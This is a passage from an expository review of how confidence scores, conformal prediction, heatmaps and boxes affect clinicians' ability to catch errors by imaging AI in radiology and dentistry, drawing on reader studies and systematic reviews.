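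Ensembles may be more useful if their members differ more. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined three different programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain, on MRI. Using their disagreement to flag outputs for review caught about 92% of the failed outlines, but it flagged 35% of all outputs. That much review might suit a research project better than a busy clinic.

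Altered copies and ensembles both detect unstable answers, but a shortcut can produce a wrong answer that is stable. If every network in an ensemble learned to recognize a pneumothorax by the chest tube, they would all report one in a patient whose lung has re-expanded but who still has the tube. Mirroring the film would leave the tube visible, so the altered copy could get the same wrong answer.

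### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the finding is present. For example, about 70 of every 100 teeth given a caries probability of 0.70 should have caries. Calibration helps a dentist decide how much checking a flag needs, but a well-calibrated model may still be unable to separate correct flags from false ones. In Hanoi, about 43% of the DenseNet's flags were correct. If the software had printed "43%" next to every flag, the probabilities would have been calibrated for that group of flags but wouldn't have helped a dentist identify the false ones.

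Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate the same point with two simulated models that give identical answers in 10,000 cases. The first model's confidence equals its true chance of being right. The second compresses all its confidence values into the range from 0.9 to 1.0 without changing their order. The calibration error is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, but confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both, with an AUROC of 0.82.

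Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides every class score by the same number. If that number is 2, two films with scores of 2.0 and 1.0 get new scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and their probabilities fall from 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.73 and 0.62. The first film still ranks above the second, so temperature scaling can't improve error detection.

*SpatialUQ* (2026) reports results for a DenseNet-121 on 25,596 NIH radiographs. After temperature scaling, the model's calibration error was only 0.0015, but its confidence detected failures with an AUROC of 0.40, worse than chance. Combining several signals gave an AUROC of 0.83. These figures aren't comparable with those from the three-site study because the paper defines failures as the quarter of predictions whose probabilities had the largest squared errors, rather than as wrong flags.

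### Unfamiliar images

Another approach is to check whether an image resembles the training data. The software can compare the network's averaged feature maps for the new image with those for the training images and warn if they differ too much. This could catch a child's film sent to a model for adults, or a photograph with a glove over half the mouth.

However, an unfamiliar image does not always lead to a wrong output. A network can correctly find a large effusion on a film from an unfamiliar machine, and it can mistake a rib crossing for a nodule on an ordinary film. In the benchmark by Bernhardt and colleagues, methods known for detecting unfamiliar images did not reliably detect errors on familiar ones. TrustScore, which uses the distance to the nearest training images of each class, worked well on some collections but clearly worse than the network's plain confidence score on the chest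 radiographs, where the network's features separated the classes less cleanly.

Similar methods can monitor a whole department. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) tested whether software could detect changes in batches of 10 to 500 retinal images, such as a change in image quality or in the share of patients with other illnesses. An alarm would show that a hospital's images have changed, but not which patient's result is wrong.

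The most practical signal may be a warning before the model runs. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents programs that check chest films, developed and tested with data from 39 centers in seven countries. *A Safety Proposal for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, suggests that manufacturers compare each patient's data with the data used to train and test the device. If the patient is an outlier, the physician could skip the software, check its output in another way or give it less weight. The announcement of this policy proposal gives no evidence that the software would make more errors on such outliers.

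### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. Suppose that a dental practice has 99 teeth with known diagnoses and wants sets that are right at least 90% of the time:

1. For each of the 99 teeth, subtract the model's probability for the true diagnosis from 1. A tooth with caries and a caries probability of 0.88 gets 0.12.
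2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new tooth, include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

A new tooth with a caries probability of 0.88 gets the set "caries", because the 0.12 probability of "no caries" is too low for that label to be included. A tooth with a caries probability of 0.55 gets the set "caries or no caries", which clearly signals doubt.

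The guarantee requires the new teeth to come from the same source as the 99, so it can fail at another practice. It also holds only on average across all teeth. If 30 of 1,000 tooth surfaces have decay, software that always answered "no caries" would be right for 97% of them but miss all 30 lesions. Developers can reduce this problem by setting separate cut-offs for diseased and healthy surfaces, but they need enough examples of each.

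Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee holds for any number of labelled cases, but its practical value depends heavily on that number. The 90% is an average over all the groups of 99 teeth the practice might have collected. For about one such group in twenty, the sets would be right less than roughly 85% of the time. With groups of only 19 teeth, that threshold drops to about 77%.

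### What clinicians can see

Confidence is the signal that a clinician is most likely to see on the screen, usually in a simplified form. ChestView US shows it with solid and dotted boxes, and Gleamer's test results can be used to estimate how often each type is right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a nodule and that every flag in those patients marks the nodule. The solid boxes would then include about 48 correct flags and 5 false ones, and the dotted boxes about 35 correct flags and 34 false ones. A solid box would therefore be right about nine times in ten, and a dotted box about half the time.

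If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had a nodule, a solid box would be right a little less than half the time and a dotted one about one time in twelve. A radiologist who learned to trust solid boxes in a lung clinic would have to trust them much less when screening healthy people.

An outline around suspected caries, like those Overjet draws, doesn't by itself show how far the score was above the threshold. ChestView's "OUT OF SCOPE" message appears only when there is no result, so it doesn't flag doubtful results. Test-time augmentation, disagreement within an ensemble and conformal sets are still mainly research methods, though a hospital might be able to add some of them from outside the software. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* (2025) describes a separate ensemble that monitors software that detects bleeding in the brain.

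The screen usually gives no warning when the model misses disease. If ChestView US draws no nodule box, the reader can't tell whether the score was just below the lower threshold or close to zero.

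## Do heatmaps and boxes help clinicians catch the model's errors?

Software rarely gives a reliable warning that a particular output is wrong, so the clinician has to notice the error. Researchers measure how often clinicians do this in reader studies, in which clinicians read the same cases under different conditions. Only cases with wrong outputs can show whether a reader checks every output or accepts every output, because both kinds of reader do well when the model is right.

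### Wrong suggestions without an explanation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on it in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews its design and results. Dratsch's team asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a mammogram is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

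| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without one. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly on their own, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40, which together make up the 60-point gap between the two columns.

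Sánchez cautions that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than clinical products make, and that nothing was at stake for patients. But the high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the effect of each wrong suggestion, because readers who see an error in every third or fourth case have more reason to become suspicious of the model than readers who see one a month.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez covers, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. Training may not be enough to keep physicians from following wrong advice. In a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the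 course may have helped somewhat.

A radiologist who gets only a suggested rating has to check it against the whole image. A box or heatmap adds a location, which could help readers catch a false flag by directing them to a spot where they see only two crossing ribs. It could also make a wrong output look better supported than it is and lead them to accept it faster.

### Heatmaps and boxes on wrong outputs

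To isolate a heatmap's effect, researchers have to compare the same model output with and without it. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each read 50 chest radiographs, seven of which showed a lung lesion. One randomly chosen group saw a score from 0 to 100 for each radiograph, where a score below 90 meant that the model suspected a lesion. The other group saw the same score and a heatmap.

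The radiologists with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for the others (difference 4.7 points, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the specificity in this table follows from the published figures:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
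| Overruled the model when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Sensitivity for lung lesions | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity (calculated) | 67.8% | 77.2% |

Radiologists overruled wrong scores slightly less often with the heatmaps than without them, by 6.9 percentage points, although the researchers report no significance test for this difference. The model's published performance implies that it was wrong on only five films (two missed lesions and three false flags), so the difference is about a third of a film per reader.

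A reader's overall accuracy depends on two rates:

accuracy = (share of outputs that are right × how often the reader follows them) + (share that are wrong × how often the reader overrules them)

With heatmaps, radiologists correctly read an average of about 4.4 more of the 45 films the model got right, and about 0.3 fewer of the five it got wrong. The whole gain came from accepting correct outputs, mostly on films without a lesion, which benefits healthy patients by sparing them further tests. The paper's discussion also attributes the gain partly to experts overruling wrong predictions more often, but the radiologists didn't do this.

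Heatmaps did help people catch the model's errors in a parallel experiment, in which 48 factory workers at Siemens looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those with only a score. A likely reason is that a worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist looking at a highlighted spot on a chest film may still not know whether it is a nodule or a blood vessel seen end-on.

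Boxes have had similarly small effects on false flags. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. In three sessions, the radiologists saw results from a supposed AI program, which the researchers had made wrong on 12 films, including eight false flags. The radiologists wrongly flagged those eight films 51.4% of the time without any AI result, 86.0% with the result alone, and 80.5% when the program also outlined the suspicious region. The difference between the last two figures is about three of the 48 readings by six radiologists of eight films.

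RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a larger experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues, which compared boxes with example images rather than with no explanation. Each of the 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI assistant, which was right on six and wrong on two. One group saw a box around the important area. The other saw a typical radiograph of the suggested disease, which the assistant had supposedly matched to the patient's radiograph.

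| | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes were clearly better than example images when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three in four physicians gave a wrong diagnosis with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the two could easily be due to chance. For example, the assistant suggested pneumonia on one film of a healthy chest. Six of the 28 physicians who saw a box correctly called the film normal, as did 11 of the 28 who saw an example image.

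Physicians shown boxes also spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds instead of 23, and agreed with it faster whether or not it was right. Prinster's team calls this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. The physicians didn't rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed that the boxes influenced them. Asking clinicians whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to learn how it affects their diagnoses.

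### When the model relies on a shortcut

Heatmaps should be most useful when a model relies on something irrelevant, because the map might reveal it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who mostly treat patients on the wards and are not radiologists. The clinicians saw descriptions and chest radiographs of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

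Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI. Of the next six, three came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, gave a high probability of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models could highlight areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and these are the changes from that baseline in percentage points:

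| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With heatmaps, clinicians regained about 2 of the 11 points they lost when using the biased model, and even this could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A gain at the upper end of that interval would be useful but would still leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

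To catch this kind of error, a clinician has to notice that the red area is in the wrong place and conclude that the prediction is unreliable. A radiologist may be better at the first step than a ward physician. The second step is hard for anyone looking at a single film, because a misplaced red area can result from a faulty heatmap as well as a faulty model. Over hundreds of patients, a reader might notice that the software reports pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80, but they would have little chance of spotting that pattern from three biased predictions.

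Seeing both models could also have affected how clinicians used the standard one. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased explanations lowered trust, which might be why heatmaps added only 1.5 points to the standard model's benefit, compared with 4.7 points in their own experiment.

### When readers disagree with the heatmap

Some radiographers in the UK are trained to write reports on X-rays as well as take them. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed 12 of these reporting radiographers images of arms and hands, then Grad-CAM heatmaps, and then the model's diagnosis. On images they considered abnormal, the radiographers fully agreed with the heatmap's location 22.2% of the time, partly agreed 31.9% and completely disagreed 45.8%. Yet their majority diagnosis matched the model's in 26 of 30 examinations.

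The radiographers trusted the system less when they agreed less with its heatmap. A badly placed heatmap can therefore reduce readers' trust in a diagnosis they agree with. If readers disagree with heatmaps this often when the diagnosis is uncontroversial, their disagreement is weak evidence that the output is wrong. The radiographers said they would change their diagnosis in only two of 216 cases. The study can't show whether they should have changed it more often, because it used their own consensus as the reference standard.

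In 2021, before that study, the same team had tested a model that often failed, although they published the results later. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities with a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. They judged each image alone, then with a heatmap, and then judged the examination after seeing the model's diagnosis and its stated confidence:

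| | Images alone | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Accuracy fell slightly in the second row, though the change was not statistically significant. It should have risen if the heatmaps had exposed the model's errors. In examinations with an abnormality, the fall after the heatmap was statistically significant, and accuracy then rose above its original level after the diagnosis.

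This may be partly because participants saw the heatmap before they knew whether the model had classified the examination as normal or abnormal, so they had to guess what the highlighted area was evidence for. Many also took part on a phone, where small fractures are hard to see. Students said more often than qualified radiographers that the heatmap had changed their mind (23.5% against 14.3%), so the effect of a misleading heatmap may depend on experience.

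### Why the results differ

The measured benefit of an explanation depends partly on what it is compared with. Senoner's team compared a heatmap with a score alone, while Prinster's team compared a box with an example image. The 7.5-point advantage of boxes in Prinster's experiment therefore doesn't measure their benefit over no explanation, because the example images may have helped or hindered clinicians.

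Some experiments can't show whether clinicians catch the model's errors, because the advice they test is always right. Gaube and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that marks on the radiograph helped physicians who weren't radiologists use correct advice. The marks could have had the opposite effect when the advice was wrong, and the experiment wouldn't have detected it.

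In the weakest common study design, the same readers look at the images first without heatmaps and then with them. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists assessed 912 CT images this way, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% while they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen the images once, and the paper reports neither a break between the readings nor a group that looked twice without heatmaps. Either familiarity with the images or the model's answer could have produced the whole gain.

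Nady and colleagues also report that their model was right on 99.5% of its test images, so a reader who copied it would have scored almost perfectly. A better design would randomly assign readers to take a second look unaided, with the model's answer, or with both the answer and a heatmap. It would also include enough wrong model answers to show whether the heatmap group accepts them more often.

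The number of wrong outputs is a problem even in the randomized experiments:

| Experiment | What the box or heatmap was compared with | Wrong outputs per reader |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | The same score alone | 5 of 50 |
| Bernstein and colleagues | The same result without a box | 12 of 90 |
| Prinster and colleagues | An example image | 2 of 8 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | The same prediction alone | 3 of 6 |
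| Rainey and colleagues (2025) | The same reader's earlier answer | About 1 of 3 |

Physicians in Prinster's study made 429 diagnoses after receiving wrong advice. Even if all of these were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of boxes would run from about 11 points worse to 6 points better. Diagnoses by the same physician or of the same film are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. An experiment like this can show that wrong advice does great harm, but it can easily miss a moderate difference between two ways of explaining the advice.

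Whether a box or heatmap helps also depends on the disease. When the software falsely flags a small nodule, a box shows the reader where to check whether anything is there. When it mistakes fluid in the lungs (pulmonary edema) for pneumonia, the hazy area is real, and the reader has to decide what caused it. A heatmap over the haze would be in the right place but give no hint that the diagnosis is wrong. In the Prinster experiment, one film showed pulmonary edema, and the wrong advice was pneumonia in the left lower lobe. Only four of the 24 physicians who saw this advice with a box diagnosed the edema.

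Some explanations in these experiments were simulated. For Prinster's team, three radiologists prepared the boxes and example images to resemble those of a high-performing system. Real heatmaps are often less convincing, as the reporting radiographers' frequent disagreement shows. Less convincing heatmaps might make readers more careful, but not necessarily about the right cases. Chapagai and colleagues found that real heatmaps were about as concentrated on the chest when the model flagged an image wrongly as when it flagged one correctly.

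### Findings the model missed

A box gives the reader something to check, but a lesion the model misses has no box, so the reader has to search the image as they would without the software. Developers could also display a heatmap for every finding the model did not report, but a network with 14 findings could then produce 14 heatmaps for every normal film.

The absence of an AI mark may still influence the reader. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from England's breast screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The group was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in ordinary screening could be quite different.

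Readers can reasonably be less suspicious of an unmarked image. Suppose that 10 of 100 films show a nodule, and that the software marks 8 of these and falsely marks 18 of the other 90. Of the 74 films left unmarked, only 2 show a nodule, so the chance of a nodule has fallen from 10% to 2.7%. But if readers search those 74 films less carefully, they are more likely to overlook the 2 nodules that the software missed.

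How strongly readers respond seems to vary a great deal. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs with boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves and told the radiologists that the sensitivity and specificity were both 80%. The boxes missed 24 lesions, and 12 healthy films had a false box. These counts follow from the published percentages:

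| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked lesions found, without boxes on display | 14 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Unmarked lesions found, with boxes on display | 17 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Falsely marked films read as healthy, without boxes | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Falsely marked films read as healthy, with boxes | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

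Radiologist 2 almost always followed the boxes and missed 14 more lesions with them than without them, while the other two radiologists did slightly better with the boxes. An average across the three would suggest that the boxes cause a moderate drop in performance, which none of them had. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest, with a median of about 5 seconds for correctly marked films, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the others.

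Eye tracking showed that on films with a correct box, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They also covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs, so the boxes didn't stop them from looking elsewhere. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support were more accurate and looked longer at the lesions but covered less of the breast. Narrower coverage matters most when the software has missed a lesion, because the reader may never look at it.

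The radiologists in Bernstein's study missed 2.7% of the abnormalities on four films when they had no AI result. When the program wrongly reported these films as negative, they missed 33.0% in the session without boxes and 20.7% in the session in which the program drew boxes on the films it reported as positive. The four films had no boxes in either session, so checking a box can't explain the drop. The radiologists may have relied less on negative results because they were used to seeing what the program's positive results were based on. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about three readings out of 24.

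Senoner's experiment is more reassuring. The model missed two of the seven lesions, yet the radiologists found 6.3 on average. Even if they found all five that the model flagged, they must have found at least about two-thirds of those it missed. The heatmaps made no difference to this. Because no group read without AI, the experiment doesn't show whether the radiologists would have found even more on their own.

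In routine screening, AI support can have a positive effect overall even if readers sometimes rely on the absence of a mark. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to mammography screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which the earlier screening had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). The trial tested a whole way of organizing the reading, so it can't show what the marks or any explanation contributed.

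To catch findings that the model misses, clinicians must be able to spot them unaided, and routine use of AI might weaken that skill. At four endoscopy centers in Poland, doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez points out that this comparison wasn't randomized and covers only the three months before and after AI was introduced, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop. His review includes no comparable study of radiologists.

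## What has been shown in dentistry?

Dental researchers often publish heatmaps with their models but have rarely tested whether the heatmaps are faithful or help dentists. The strongest dental trials instead measured how dentists' readings change when software marks suspected disease on a radiograph.

### Two reviews with different rules

Al-Hammad and colleagues searched the literature in April and May 2026, screened 1,093 records and included 61 studies. Each study had to apply AI to images of the teeth, jaws or face and include an explicit form of explanation, such as a heatmap or a model designed to be interpretable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* (Thaweesapphithak, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to August 2025 and included 19 studies from 100 records.

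Thaweesapphithak and colleagues also accepted data other than images. The 19 studies in their review include two on the bacteria of patients at risk of early childhood caries, one that predicts falls in older adults, and one on the properties of filling materials. The reviewers also counted what they call proxy explanations, such as boxes, highlights or text markers linked to a prediction, even though these don't reveal how the model reached it. A trial of software that marks caries on bitewings therefore counts as a study of explainable AI in their review, but Al-Hammad and colleagues don't include it.

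Only one study clearly appears in both reviews. In it, Motmaen and colleagues present a model that predicts tooth extractions from panoramic radiographs. The two totals therefore refer to different sets of studies, and the reviews agree mainly that the evidence is weak.

Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method that Al-Hammad and colleagues counted. This is what the researchers in the 61 studies did to check their explanations and models:

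| | Studies (out of 61) |
|---|---|
| Checked in some way that the explanation was in a sensible place | 56 |
| Had a clinician or other expert review the explanations | 28 |
| Measured localization formally, for example against outlined lesions | 6 |
| Measured usability | 3 |
| Measured clinicians' trust | 1 |
| Tested faithfulness | 0 |
| Tested the model on an independent dataset from elsewhere | 2 |

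Most of the 56 checks consisted of someone looking at the heatmaps. Al-Hammad and colleagues also counted 16 reader studies. They defined a reader study as any structured assessment of cases or model outputs by human readers, so these studies may not all have measured whether heatmaps changed a diagnosis.

Of the six studies that measured localization, three used panoramic radiographs, two used intraoral photographs and one used intraoral radiographs. None used CBCT, although 13 of the full set of 61 studies did. Only five of the 61 used bitewing or periapical radiographs, on which much of the commercial software marks caries.

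The two studies with external validation were about orofacial pain and orthodontics, so none of the 13 studies on caries or the two on root canal problems tested its model at another institution. Forensic studies were the largest group, with 15.

Al-Hammad and colleagues judged 48 of the 61 studies to have a high risk of bias. Thaweesapphithak and colleagues report a high risk in 14 of 19 studies in their text, but in only 12 in their table. Common reasons were small, single-clinic datasets and weak reference standards.

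### Heatmaps on radiographs

Hatipoglu Palaz and colleagues computed several kinds of map for several networks, which makes their study unusually informative. Their own network classified 394 of 400 test images correctly for infraocclusion, in which a primary molar sits lower than its neighbors. The 400 images include rotated and otherwise altered copies of about 135 original crops, so they provide less independent evidence than 400 separate images would.

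For one child with infraocclusion, the Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad maps were brightest around the dental arches. The occlusion map, which shows where covering part of the image lowers the network's confidence, was centered on the central incisors and the bone around them. The researchers write that this map corroborates the other two.

It is better read as a warning. Infraocclusion affects molars at the back of the mouth, so covering the front teeth shouldn't matter much. The classifier was also supposed to receive only a crop of the premolars and molars, so it is unclear why the incisors were in the image. The network may have used the front teeth as a clue to the child's age, or the covering square may have lowered the confidence just by making the image look unnatural. Covering the incisors and the affected molar in many test images, with random areas as a control, would help to distinguish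 between these explanations.

One of the other networks compared, EfficientNetB0, classified every test image as normal and so found none of the infraoccluded molars. Two pediatric dentists on the research team interpreted the maps, and the paper rates the anatomical coherence of this network's maps as "moderate". A ResNeXt50 network with an accuracy of 87% was rated only "low-moderate". These ratings come from a single case, but they show that a network can fail completely at a task and still produce a map that dentists find fairly plausible.

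Van Nistelrooij and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with areas that three dentists had outlined on bitewings and periapical radiographs. They overlaid the two, saw that they overlapped, and concluded that the models used the same areas as the dentists. The paper gives no overlap score and no comparison with a map from an untrained network. Without these, a reader can't tell how much overlap to expect by chance on a crop that a single tooth mostly fills.

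The map display also hides some possible errors. The network receives a square crop that can include parts of neighboring teeth, but the display cuts each map off at the edge of the tooth's own box. If a crown on the next tooth had raised the caries score, the clinician would see no color on that crown.

For periapical lesions, the cut-off removes part of the diseased area. The researchers note that a tooth's box often doesn't contain the whole lesion and suggest this as a reason for the model's low sensitivity. The system also makes maps only for findings it reports, so the lesions it misses have no map. In their discussion, van Nistelrooij and colleagues are more cautious and write that the maps aren't precise enough for a deeper understanding of the model's decisions.

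### A heatmap on CBCT

Burlea and colleagues trained a 3D network to separate patients with periodontitis from healthy ones. On the test scans, it had an AUROC of 0.729, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.599 to 0.850. The published rates at their chosen threshold correspond to these counts for the 61 test patients:

| | Periodontitis | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Network reported periodontitis | 18 | 22 |
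| Network reported healthy | 1 | 20 |

The network classified 38 patients (62%) correctly. Calling every patient healthy would have been correct for 42, but would have missed every patient with disease.

In correctly classified patients with periodontitis, the Grad-CAM maps were brightest at the alveolar crest (the upper edge of the bone around the teeth) and at the furcations (where the roots of a molar divide). Periodontitis destroys bone in both places. Burlea and colleagues say this makes them more confident that the model uses structures relevant to the disease, but they warn that Grad-CAM can also highlight edges and changes in density.

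But healthy patients have an alveolar crest too. Before training, Burlea and colleagues centered each scan on the dental arches, and each block of the heatmap is wider than a molar, so a bright block near the teeth will often contain some of the crest. Comparing the heatmaps for the 18 correct reports with those for the 22 false ones would be more useful. If both groups are brightest at the crest, a dentist can't use the heatmaps to recognize the false reports. The dataset has no outlines of the bone loss, so the researchers couldn't measure localization.

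It is also unclear which class the maps explain. According to the methods section, the researchers computed them for the predicted class, but a figure caption gives the true class. The two differ only when the network is wrong. If it calls a healthy patient diseased, a map for the predicted class shows the evidence for periodontitis, while a map for the true class shows the evidence against it. In a clinic, only a map for the predicted class is possible, because nobody knows the true class yet.

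### Heatmaps on intraoral photographs

Eleven of the studies in the review by Al-Hammad and colleagues used photographs taken inside the mouth, and six of those were about caries. In five of the six, the researchers assessed the heatmaps only qualitatively, and in the sixth they measured localization.

In their review, Thaweesapphithak and colleagues describe a larger project by Adnan and colleagues, who used 7,465 intraoral photographs to validate models that a smartphone app uses to detect caries. One model had a sensitivity of 85.6%, and 90.7% of its detections were correct, which the reviewers describe as comparable to junior dentists. The reviewers also rate the study as having a high risk of bias, partly because of its reference standard.

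That project used EigenCAM as its explanation method, which displays the pattern that accounts for the most variation in a network's feature maps. Unlike Grad-CAM, it uses neither the class score nor its gradients. An EigenCAM map therefore shows where the network responded strongly, but not whether that response raised, lowered or had no effect on the caries score. A shiny metal filling could dominate the map without contributing to the output.

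The app also needs a box or similar mark to show the user which tooth it has flagged, and the model's own detections are enough for that. To add anything, the EigenCAM map would have to help explain why the model flagged that tooth. Even a faithful map couldn't do this if decay and a harmless brown stain were in the same groove, since both would produce a bright spot there. Staining may also act as a shortcut, as researchers suspect it does in oral cancer detection from photographs. They could test this for caries by removing the brown color from one copy of a photograph and the broken edge of the cavity from another, then comparing how much each edit lowers the score.

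### Do explanations help people understand a dental model?

Only one study in the review by Thaweesapphithak and colleagues measured human understanding. In that study, Dangsungnoen and colleagues trained a model to predict a person's sex from a panoramic radiograph, which forensic dentists do to help identify human remains. They combined SHAP maps with written explanations from Gemini, Google's language model, which drew on retrieved documents. Their 24 participants were students of dentistry and data science.

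The review reports that the explanations improved understanding and trust, with values of 7.29 and 3.85. It doesn't state the scales, so 3.85 could be a high score out of 5 or a low one out of 10. The review also rates the study as having a high risk of bias.

Even a clear improvement in both scores would not show that the students could recognize a wrong prediction. A well-written explanation can make people feel they understand a model even if it doesn't describe what the model did. A better test would compare how often people reject wrong predictions with and without the explanations.

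It would also need practicing dentists and a task from their work. Students who estimate sex from a radiograph have little experience with which to judge the model's answer, whereas dentists who read bitewings every day form their own view before looking at the software.

Al-Hammad and colleagues don't list this experiment among their 61 studies, so the one study in their review that measured trust is a different one. The two reviews contain very little research on how explanations affect people, and neither describes an experiment showing that heatmaps help dentists catch more of a model's errors.

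### Marks for early caries

The trials with dentists tested marks, which are localized outputs and not explanations.

Devlin and colleagues ran a randomized trial of AssistDent, software that places prompts on bitewings where it suspects caries confined to the enamel. According to Thaweesapphithak and colleagues, the trial included 23 dentists and 24 bitewings. The trial is the only study in their review that they rated at low risk of bias in every domain. Sensitivity was higher with the software than without it (75.8% vs. 44.3%), but specificity was lower (85.4% vs. 96.3%).

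Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tooth surfaces have early caries. The rates from the trial then give these results:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Carious surfaces found | 44 | 76 |
| Carious surfaces missed | 56 | 24 |
| Sound surfaces called carious | 33 | 131 |
| Share of surfaces called carious that are carious | 57% | 37% |
| Share of surfaces called sound that are sound | 94% | 97% |

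With AI, for example, the dentists would call 75.8 + 900 × 0.146 = 207 surfaces carious and be right about 75.8 of them, or 37%. They would find about 32 more lesions than without AI but wrongly call about 98 more sound surfaces carious, or about three extra false alarms for each extra lesion found. The trade-off would look better in patients with more decay. If 300 of the 1,000 surfaces were carious, 69% of the surfaces called carious with AI would actually be carious, compared with 84% without it.

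Part of the change may come from dentists reporting caries more readily. A standard model of such decisions assumes that the dentist forms an impression of how decayed each surface looks and reports caries when this impression exceeds a cut-off. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width for sound and carious surfaces, the results without AI imply that the two curves are Φ⁻¹(0.443) + Φ⁻¹(0.963) = 1.64 standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve.

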